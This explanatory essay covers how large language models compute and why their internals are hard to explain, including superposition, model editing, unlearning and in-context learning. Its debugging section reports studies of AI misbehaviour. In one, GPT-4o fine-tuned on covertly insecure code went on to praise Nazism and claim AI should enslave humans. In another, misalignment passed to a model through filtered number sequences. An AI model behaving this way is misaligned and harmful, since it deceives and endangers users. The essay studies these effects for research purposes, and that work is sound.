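# How to explain what happens inside large language models, and how to test comparisons with human cognition

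## What is inside a large language model, and why is it hard to explain?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers write the program and choose the text it learns from, but they do not write the rules it uses to favour one word over another. Those rules develop during training, an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers to improve the predictions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms by studying a model's internal representations and computations.

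### From a prompt to a prediction

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a 200-line program that learns from about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones. It uses the same basic design, the transformer, as large commercial systems, but is small enough for a reader to follow every number it computes. For example, given the prompt "emm", it predicts which letter comes next.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model handles, and gives each a number. In microgpt a token is a single letter, so "e" becomes 4 and "m" becomes 12, and one extra token marks where a name begins and ends. Large models have a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, in which a common word is one token and a rare word is split into several. These numbers are only labels, so the program looks up a vector to compute with for each token, in microgpt a list of 16 numbers, and adds a second vector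 that depends on the token's position. The two m's have the same token vector but different positions, so their combined vectors differ.

Attention comes next, and it is the only step that passes information between positions. The program computes a query from the vector at the last "m", and a key and a value from the vector at every position so far. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value passes to the last "m". Karpathy suggests, as an illustration, that the query here might amount to a search for recent vowels, which the key at "e" would match. Nothing in the code guarantees that the trained model does this. Several of these operations, called attention heads, run in parallel; microgpt has four.

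A feed-forward layer (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each position separately. In microgpt, it computes 64 weighted sums of the position's 16 numbers, replaces every negative result with zero, and combines the 64 results back into 16 numbers. Each of the 64 units in the middle is called a neuron.

Neither step overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes:

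h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this formula through a whole model: at any depth, the running vector equals the vector from the first lookup plus everything that the attention and feed-forward steps have added since. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The additive form matters for what follows in the field, because it lets them ask what each component contributed to the total. The formula does leave out a rescaling of the vectors between steps, and Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge that it simplifies the newest architectures, though it fits most of the model families whose design is public. Microgpt has a single layer. The largest models have more than a hundred, with vectors of over 10,000 numbers.

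After the last layer, the program turns the vector at the final "m" into 27 scores, one for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities. It draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws the token that ends a name. A chat assistant writes its answers in the same way. The user's question and the reply so far form one document, which the model continues token by token.

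### How training sets the numbers

Throughout the calculation, the program uses numbers called weights, often also called parameters, that stay the same for every prompt. They include the entries of the vectors that the program looks up and the multipliers that turn a vector into a query, a key or a value. Microgpt has 4,192 weights, about half of them in the feed-forward layer, while large models have hundreds of billions.

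The weights start out random. In each round of training, the model predicts each letter of a name from the letters before it. Each prediction is scored as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. The score is 0 if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. With random weights, each of the 27 tokens gets a probability of about 1/27, for a score of 3.3. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the score, and how steeply, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. No one assigns a job to any particular weight. After 1,000 rounds, microgpt's score is around 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9 per cent for the correct letter, up from under 4.

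After this first phase, the model continues documents but does not yet behave like an assistant. To turn it into one, companies first train it in the same way on example conversations instead of documents. They then have it generate its own answers, which are scored by people, another model or an automatic check, and adjust the weights to favour answers that score well. The architecture stays the same, so the finished assistant differs from the original model only in its weights.

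### Program, weights and activations

People use "the model" to mean the program, the weights or the activations. The program is the code that carries out the lookups, sums and multiplications. Training microgpt on city names instead of first names would greatly change its output but leave the program the same. The weights are the numbers that training produces from the data, and they account for all the differences between a model of first names and a model of cities. The activations are the numbers that the program computes while turning a particular input into an output, and they change with each new prompt even though the weights don't. For the input "emm", they include the queries and keys, the 64 neuron values at the last letter, and the running vector after each step.

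Anyone who has a model's files can read all of this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which neuroscientists do not have. The article adds that the numbers do not explain the model's behavior, and that nobody can predict by reading them how the model will answer a new prompt.

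Large language models are hard to explain partly because they contain so many numbers. A deeper difficulty, which would remain in a small model, is that a single number often has no meaning of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a thought experiment. If we apply a random, reversible linear transformation to the vectors of all the tokens, and build the reverse transformation into the weights applied to those vectors, every number in the vectors changes but the model's outputs stay exactly the same. So it makes no sense to ask what the seventh number in such a vector stands for.

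Neurons in a feed-forward layer are more promising to interpret, because the step that replaces negative values with zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes each one a special direction in the layer's activations. Some neurons do have a clear role, such as those that researchers found respond to curves in an image-recognition network. Elhage and colleagues found that such neurons are rare in language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads are too, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

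### Features and superposition

Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input or the task that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. On this view, the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. The idea came from a well-known result with word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

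It is hard to define a feature more strictly. Elhage and colleagues consider counting any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", or only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein model had learned before any chemist discovered it. They settle for properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues propose criteria that an experimenter can check. The feature's activation should predict the presence of the property, and changing the activation should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

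If features are directions, how many fit into one vector? Only two directions on a flat sheet can be at right angles to each other, and only n in a space of n dimensions. Superposition is the name for what happens when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that some of the directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three features in two dimensions. Let the features be that a text is in French, that it mentions a dog and that it contains a date, and give them directions 120 degrees apart:

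- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- date: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. We read a feature by multiplying the activation entry by entry with that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. For a French text that mentions no dog or date, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for French is 1, and the other two totals are −0.5 and become 0, so all three readings are correct. For a French text that mentions a dog but no date, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for the dog and 0 for the date, so the right features are detected, but at half their strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). A text with none of the features has the same activation, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish the two texts.

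The arrangement works well when features are rare. If each of the three appeared independently in one text in a hundred, two or more would coincide in only about three texts in ten thousand, so the network could track an extra property with few errors. But the arrangement makes individual neurons harder to interpret. The first of the two numbers is 1 for French and −0.5 for a dog or a date, so anyone who examined that neuron alone would find that it responded to all three.

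Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through ordinary training. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

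It is a hypothesis that this happens in large language models, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as Shi and colleagues show with a counterexample of two features in two dimensions. Rotating the features' directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that some of what models represent does not lie along straight directions. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their own toy results carry over to real networks. On any of these accounts, the meaningful units need not coincide with the numbers in the files, so researchers have to find them, and the methods for doing so have their own problems.

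Features describe what a model represents at some point in its computation. A circuit is a proposed explanation of how the model gets from one point to the next. It consists of connected components, such as attention heads, neurons or features, that carry out a particular computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, they raise the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

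### Marr's three levels

Identifying a circuit answers only one kind of question about a model. Researchers usually sort these questions using a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. His main example was a supermarket cash register.

An explanation at the computational level covers what a device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. For example, a calculator adds. Addition is right for a shopping bill because the order of the items should not affect the total, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions are enough to define addition, however the machine works inside.

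The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. To add 27 and 15, a calculator that works in decimal digits adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and moves to the next column. A machine that works in binary adds 11011 and 1111 to get 101010, then converts the result back to 42. A user cannot tell from the answer alone which machine produced it. But Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. For example, binary machines cannot store 0.1 exactly, so a tiny error in the last decimal place sometimes reveals that a machine works in binary.

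The implementation level describes how the procedure is physically carried out. A child with a pencil may follow the same column-by-column procedure as the calculator's transistors, and Marr mentions a machine built from wooden construction toys that played noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level they start from the training objective, which is known exactly because people wrote it. It implies that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is common text, even in tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. In experiments they report, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29,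 which people write less often. The training objective explains this gap but not how the model counts.

Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, although a language model's physical machinery is, strictly speaking, computer chips. A claim about a circuit often spans both the algorithmic and implementation levels. For example, "find the previous occurrence and copy what followed it" describes an algorithm, and naming the attention heads that do this describes its implementation.

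We know all three levels for a calculator because its designers chose the algorithm before they built the circuitry. For a language model, we know the objective and every weight, but not the algorithm that connects them, which may not be one that a person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that had learned addition on a clock face, where the count starts again after the highest number. It used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than carrying digits. Researchers recognised this method only after they had analysed the inside of the trained network.

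## Why does debugging a model differ from debugging a program?

Debugging means finding out why a program gives a wrong result and fixing it. Programmers usually reproduce the fault, compare the result with a specification of what the program should do, locate the cause, change it, and check that nothing else broke. This routine works because people wrote the program's rules. The rules inside a language model come from training, which affects each of these steps.

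### One wrong answer in a program

Here is a short program that gives the number of days in February:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

For 1900, the program returns 29 days for February, but the correct number is 28. The programmer runs it again and gets the same result, as anyone would on any computer. The specification is the calendar rule that a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. The error is in the second line, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4.

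An obvious correction is to exclude every year divisible by 100. This correctly gives 28 days for February 1900, but it also gives 28 for February 2000, which had 29. If the programmer has kept a test for 2000 from earlier work, known as a regression test, it fails and reveals the mistake. After a second correction, the line contains the whole calendar rule, so the programmer can be sure of the answer for every year, including those that nobody tested.

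### The same answer from a model

Suppose a chat assistant also answers 29. It picks its tokens at random, so the next attempt may produce 28. Switching off the random choice does not always make the answers identical. A company's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word. Someone who has the weights can control all this and replay the calculation exactly, but a politer wording of the question may still get a different answer. The fault therefore has to be measured as a rate over many runs and wordings.

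The calendar still determines the right answer, which is 28 days. But nobody trained the model to follow the calendar. It was first trained to predict text, and if most of the text about February 1900 gave 29 days, 29 was the correct prediction. For many other requests, such as advice about a quarrel, no rule determines a single right output.

Locating the cause is harder still, because no line of code contains the leap-year rule. The model may have memorised a false statement about 1900, or it may apply a rule of thumb that ignores centuries. Either way, a large share of its weights takes part in the calculation. An engineer could search the training data instead, but FineWeb, a public dataset, has about 11 trillion words, which would take one person some 85,000 years to read. Even reading all the data might not reveal the cause. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden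 signals in data*, researchers generated sequences of numbers with a misaligned model, one prone to malicious or deceptive answers. They filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

To change the answer, the engineer can put the correct fact into the prompt, train the model further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning), or use a method that calculates changes to selected weights (model editing). None of these methods involves reading a rule and rewriting it, as an engineer can do when debugging a program.

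Suppose the assistant now answers that February 1900 had 28 days. It may still be wrong about whether 1 March 1900 came the day after 28 February, or whether 2000 was a leap year. One line of the program determines all these answers, but in the model they may depend on separate mechanisms, which may share weights with answers about cookery or chemistry. Saved tests cover only the prompts they contain, so a fault that seems fixed can return when the question is worded differently.

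### Does locating a fact show where to change it?

Finding the faulty line in a program also shows what to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same holds for facts in a language model. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and used a method called causal tracing to locate each one. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. When copying a group of layers restored a lot of it, they concluded that those layers carried the fact.

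They then edited the facts at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If p is the probability of that false answer, the score for an edit is

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

which is 1 when the edit works completely. The average was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last. Edits should have worked best where tracing had placed the fact, but at layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised the figure to 94.8.

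Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That left plenty of variation unexplained, so tracing's small contribution can't be put down only to edits that nearly always succeed. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where the model carries information and still be a poor guide to where an engineer should intervene. They tested short factual prompts in English on GPT-J and a smaller model, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

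Perhaps tracing pointed to the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the place themselves. They studied unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, using two models of 7 and 8 billion weights and a set of questions about invented authors. When they trained a model on the knowledge they would later remove, they let training change only a random tenth of the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. They then removed the knowledge by changing either those same vectors or a different random tenth. Across four removal methods, changing the same vectors made no detectable difference (every p-value was above 0.3), though with five runs per condition they could have missed a small benefit.

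Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, found more value in knowing where a model stores information. They planted personal details of invented people in randomly chosen individual weights, then checked whether existing unlearning methods changed those weights specifically. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the existing method that was best at making models forget the details scored 0.515. A simple method given the locations of those weights scored 0.915. Models treated with either method revealed little when prompted for the email addresses. The team then briefly trained the models on other people's details and prompted them again. Fewer of the deleted addresses came back in the models treated with the method that used the true locations. For phone and licence numbers, the two methods prevented recovery equally well.

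The results are compatible if many different changes can suppress an answer but only some remove what produces it. Lee and colleagues compared what the models forgot and retained, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the knowledge back. Both teams studied facts that they had confined to chosen weights. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts this way, and may spread a fact across so many weights that trying to locate it isn't useful.

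### What else does an edit change?

Early reports gave success rates of about 96 per cent for model editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to questions that a model had answered wrongly, and on average only 38.5 per cent of the answers became correct. The difference came mostly from the testing. Earlier tests had the model predict each token of the answer with the correct preceding tokens supplied, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer was "28", the cut-off would let a model pass with "28, or 29 in leap years such as 1900". Single edits did little damage to unrelated answers. But real corrections arrive one after another, and after 1,000 successive edits the success rate was around 10 per cent.

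Ren, Song and colleagues measured the damage in more detail in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026). On a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, a long series of ROME edits reduced nearly every score to zero, and the model's mathematical ability collapsed after 100 edits. AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect other knowledge, left that ability almost intact. With AlphaEdit, the model gave 46 per cent of the intended answers, but its score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5 to 8. A method that stores the new facts outside the model and adds the relevant one to the prompt reached 90 per cent with no loss on unrelated questions, but it made answers slower.

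Their explanation is geometrical. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction k, they divide the change that an edit causes, c, by the usual size of the activations in that direction:

R = |c| / usual size

R is the size of a change divided by the typical size of activations in that direction. A change of 0.1 is negligible where activations are typically around 100 (R = 0.001), but where they are typically around 0.01, it is ten times their size (R = 10). Ren and colleagues call this explanation of the damage from editing a hypothesis that could prove false. Higher R went with worse scores on unrelated questions for ROME (a correlation of −0.91), but there was no relation for AlphaEdit, so R cannot account for all the damage.

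Later results disagree about how well better methods can prevent this. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes an editing method that limits changes to weights on which other abilities depend. With this method, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. In the same tests, AlphaEdit reduced performance in coding and science, whereas Ren and colleagues had found that its reasoning scores held steady. How much damage a method appears to do therefore depends partly on which abilities are tested and after how many edits. *MedKIT* (2026) tested corrections to medical knowledge and found that AlphaEdit and a relative of ROME disturbed related facts and general abilities, while methods that did not change the weights had almost no such effect.

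Superposition, the overlap of features in a model's activations, may be one reason why a change to a model affects more than its target. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and the methods for removing knowledge the same. Models with less entangled representations lost less of their other knowledge. The problem may therefore be partly specific to current models, and developers might be able to train models that are easier to correct.

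### When a narrow change has broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, recommend illegal acts and assert that AI should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of such questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

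In control experiments, the effect did not appear when models were trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests. It also did not appear when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a security course. Because the flawed code was identical in that last comparison, the code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent the examples imply makes the difference.

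Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that much of this misalignment can be predicted before training. They ran 822 prompts through models that had not yet had the harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it was calculated from averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so single answers are less predictable than the figure suggests. Fine-tuning examples written as requests for advice also misaligned models more than examples with the same content written as code, and changing the format alone reduced the misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

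Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes it to a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning and correspond to a kind of character. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4 per cent. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition. Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general change of character. They found that the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one in a model trained on medical advice, and that removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made that model worse. The two studies used different interventions,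 and neither result refutes the other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats the breadth of the effect as unexplained.

Some reported details have not held up under further checks. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one model by training it on risky financial advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 examples of sound advice, and further training on risky advice then failed to misalign it again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice misaligned the model again. Without that check, the recovery would have been credited to the quality of the advice.

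### Is a model software at all?

David Manheim's 2024 essay *AI Is Not Software* argues that calling models software misleads people. He describes software as instructions that people write to get a result they have decided on, with tests for the cases they expect. He compares a model to a wedding photograph, which is not software even though software makes, stores and displays it. Nobody repairs a bad picture by rerunning the camera's code. Similarly, people write the code that trains and runs a model, but nobody chooses the numbers that determine its answers, and there is no list of required features to check those numbers against. When developers dislike the results, they train the model further or reword the prompt. Users have also discovered abilities that no engineer specified, such as working out where someone took a photograph, months after a model's release.

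Several readers of the essay objected. One proposed using "data" for the weights and "software" for the code that uses them, and saying only that some familiar expectations about software fail here. Another pointed out that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts by measuring how often a component fails, adding a backup, and writing ordinary code that takes control when the risk is high. Manheim replied that these methods work just as well for factories, and that thinking of a model as software tends to hide the distinctive ways it fails.

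The contrast also assumes that ordinary software is easier to understand and fix than it often is. Large programs run to millions of lines, and no one person understands them. Even a known fault isn't always safe to correct. Microsoft Excel still wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Its developers copied the error from an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two programs could share files, and correcting it now would shift the dates in existing spreadsheets.

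Systems spread over many computers can fail even when no line of code is faulty. Suppose a server slows down for a minute. The programs waiting for it resend their requests, as designed, and the repeated requests keep the server overloaded after the original cause has passed. Each program meets its specification, but the combination fails, and an engineer may never reproduce the failure because it depended on the traffic at that moment.

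A model is easier to study in one respect, because anyone with its files can copy it, replay a calculation with the same random choices, stop at any layer, change one number and continue. Few engineers can do that with a bank's payment system. This access does not guarantee an explanation. Other components may compensate for one that an experimenter removes, and standard neuroscientific methods revealed little about how even a simple microprocessor works.

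### Which debugging habits survive

Reproducing the fault is still the first step, as long as one records how often it occurs and under which wordings. Of the usual debugging methods, controlled comparison works best on models. A researcher can train two copies of a model on data that differ in one respect. Betley and colleagues isolated the effect of the user's request this way, and Rao and colleagues discovered the effect of answer length. Regression tests are still worth keeping, and they should include abilities that seem unrelated to the repair, but a pass is evidence only about prompts like those in the tests. No one can yet settle the remaining cases by reading a model's weights, as one could by reading the corrected line of the February program.

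When debugging a model, one cannot generally assume that the fault lies in one place or that a repair will affect only its target. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four researchers who maintain neural networks, too few to show what is typical. The researchers' tools helped them notice problems but rarely helped explain them. One researcher found that a model did badly on names associated with a certain ethnic group, so they collected more such names and retrained the model without looking for a mechanism. Other problems were ordinary bugs, such as input data in the wrong shape, and all five steps apply to those as usual.

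People often sum up the difference by saying that models are "grown, not built", and Manheim too writes of growing a model. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but people do design the architecture, the training objective and the data. Engineers also have more control than gardeners do. They can go back to a saved model and train it again under slightly different conditions. They can also decide roughly where a model stores some information, as Boglioni and colleagues did when they confined personal details to chosen weights. The methods a model learns can sometimes be explained, though the word "grown" may suggest otherwise. For example, researchers worked out the method used by the small transformer that learned to add on a clock face.

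## What would count as a scientific explanation of a model's internals?

Researchers could explain the clock-arithmetic transformer partly because they already knew it was adding. For much of what a large language model does, people disagree about what needs explaining as well as about the explanation. One example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a large model continues with "Nairobi" without being told to name capitals.

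A description of this ability covers what happens, for instance that accuracy rises as the prompt includes more examples. A prediction is about what will happen with a prompt or model that nobody has tried. A law is a regularity that holds across many cases. A mechanism explains how the behaviour happens, and consists of parts and operations organised so that they produce it.

An explanation can have one of these without the others. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives everyday examples. Reports of shark attacks might help someone predict high ice-cream sales, because hot weather increases both, but the attacks don't cause the sales. Someone who says that a heated metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated has cited a law without giving the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more and sit further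 apart on average, so the rod gets longer.

Research usually has to start with a description of the model's behavior. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that seemed to have a hidden vocabulary of invented words, each linked to a kind of image. Until researchers establish what triggers the effect and how far it extends, they will have difficulty knowing what to look for inside the network.

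### Explaining in-context learning by its parts

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that most in-context learning comes from the pair of attention heads that continues "Mrs" with "Dursley". The first head, in an early layer, records in the vector at "Dursley" that the previous token was "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, a head in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" matches, so this head copies "Dursley" into the running vector and raises its probability. The later head, called an induction head, relies on what the earlier head has written, so a one-layer model such as microgpt cannot use this method.

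To find induction heads in larger models, Olsson and colleagues ran the models on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made the model more likely to predict that token. Because the tokens were random, memorised phrases can't explain the result.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly became better at using context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the models' ability to use context. The researchers acknowledged that for large models, they had only correlational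 evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning.

They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text once it has read more of it:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The loss is the −log p used in training, so a more negative score means the model gains more from context. Many other researchers instead measure few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few worked examples. The two measures may not track the same ability.

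Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that they don't. They compared induction heads with another group of heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. To identify the other group, they gave each model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and calculated

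p(correct answer with the replacement) − p(correct answer without it)

For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "Nairobi" from 0.05 to 0.30, the head would score 0.25. A high score suggests that the head's output carries a signal to later layers about which task to perform. Researchers call this signal a function vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that some of the heads that contribute to function vectors do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

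Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, as earlier studies had reported. But heads that scored high as induction heads tended to score fairly high as function-vector heads too, so the damage could have come from the function-vector heads among those removed. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of harm. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Induction heads may therefore explain much of how models use long texts, but much less of how large models learn a task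 from examples.

Even this division may depend on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard model of 3 billion weights with two others. One started shallow and gained depth by duplicating layers, and the other ran the same block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for predicting later tokens.

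The induction heads also don't work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that switching off the strongest induction head in small open models clearly impaired copying in three of them, but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. Barez and colleagues likewise say that the two-head circuit is sufficient in a small two-layer model, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

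### Explaining it as inference

Another way to explain in-context learning is to ask what an ideal learner would conclude from the prompt. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence arrives. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) applied this to small transformers they trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws.

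Suppose that training included only two urns, equally common, in which 60 and 20 per cent of the balls were red. The prompt shows three red balls. A memorising learner assumes that they came from one of the urns it knows:

P(red) = sum over urns of P(urn given the balls so far) × share of red in that urn

Three reds are 27 times as likely from the 60 per cent urn, so the answer is (27/28 × 0.6) + (1/28 × 0.2), or about 59 per cent. A generalising learner allows for any urn. If all proportions of red are equally likely beforehand, its answer is

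P(red) = (reds so far + 1) / (balls so far + 2)

which is 4/5, or 80 per cent. After 98 reds in a row, the generalising learner's answer is 99 per cent, but the memorising learner's can never exceed 60.

Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two answers. With equal weights, the prediction here would be about 69 per cent. The weights change during training according to how well each strategy predicts the data and how complex it is. Memorising becomes more complex as the number of urns grows, so having more urns favours generalising. But memorising usually predicts the training data better, and with enough training this advantage outweighs the complexity. That would explain why some models first learn a general method and later lose it, which is puzzling if one looks only at the finished model's heads.

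After fitting three free parameters, the team could predict the models' outputs almost perfectly without looking at the weights, even under conditions they had not used for the fitting. They also derived and confirmed a new prediction, that the time before a model switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If this relationship held for many kinds of models and data, it would be a candidate for a law.

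These tasks have known ideal answers, but nobody can write down the full set of hypotheses behind ordinary text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to large models by treating a model's output as inference about hidden concepts. Even if this succeeds, it would not show that the model carries out the calculation step by step, because quite different procedures can give almost the same probabilities.

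### Explaining it by the training data

Training data can explain when a model learns from context. Kapl and colleagues trained small models on sequences of eight labelled images followed by one to classify. When each class kept the same label throughout training, a model could either compare the last image with the others or memorise each class's label. The models' ability to learn new labels from context rose early and then gradually declined as memorisation improved. In a separate test, the labels changed in every sequence, so memorising them was useless, and all the models they tried learned from context almost perfectly.

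Researchers can ask the same question about a single component. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that estimates which training samples most influenced a particular head or feature. The researchers checked the estimates by removing or adding such samples during training. This kind of explanation covers why a head formed in one training run, but not how the head works.

### Four ways in which the explanations differ

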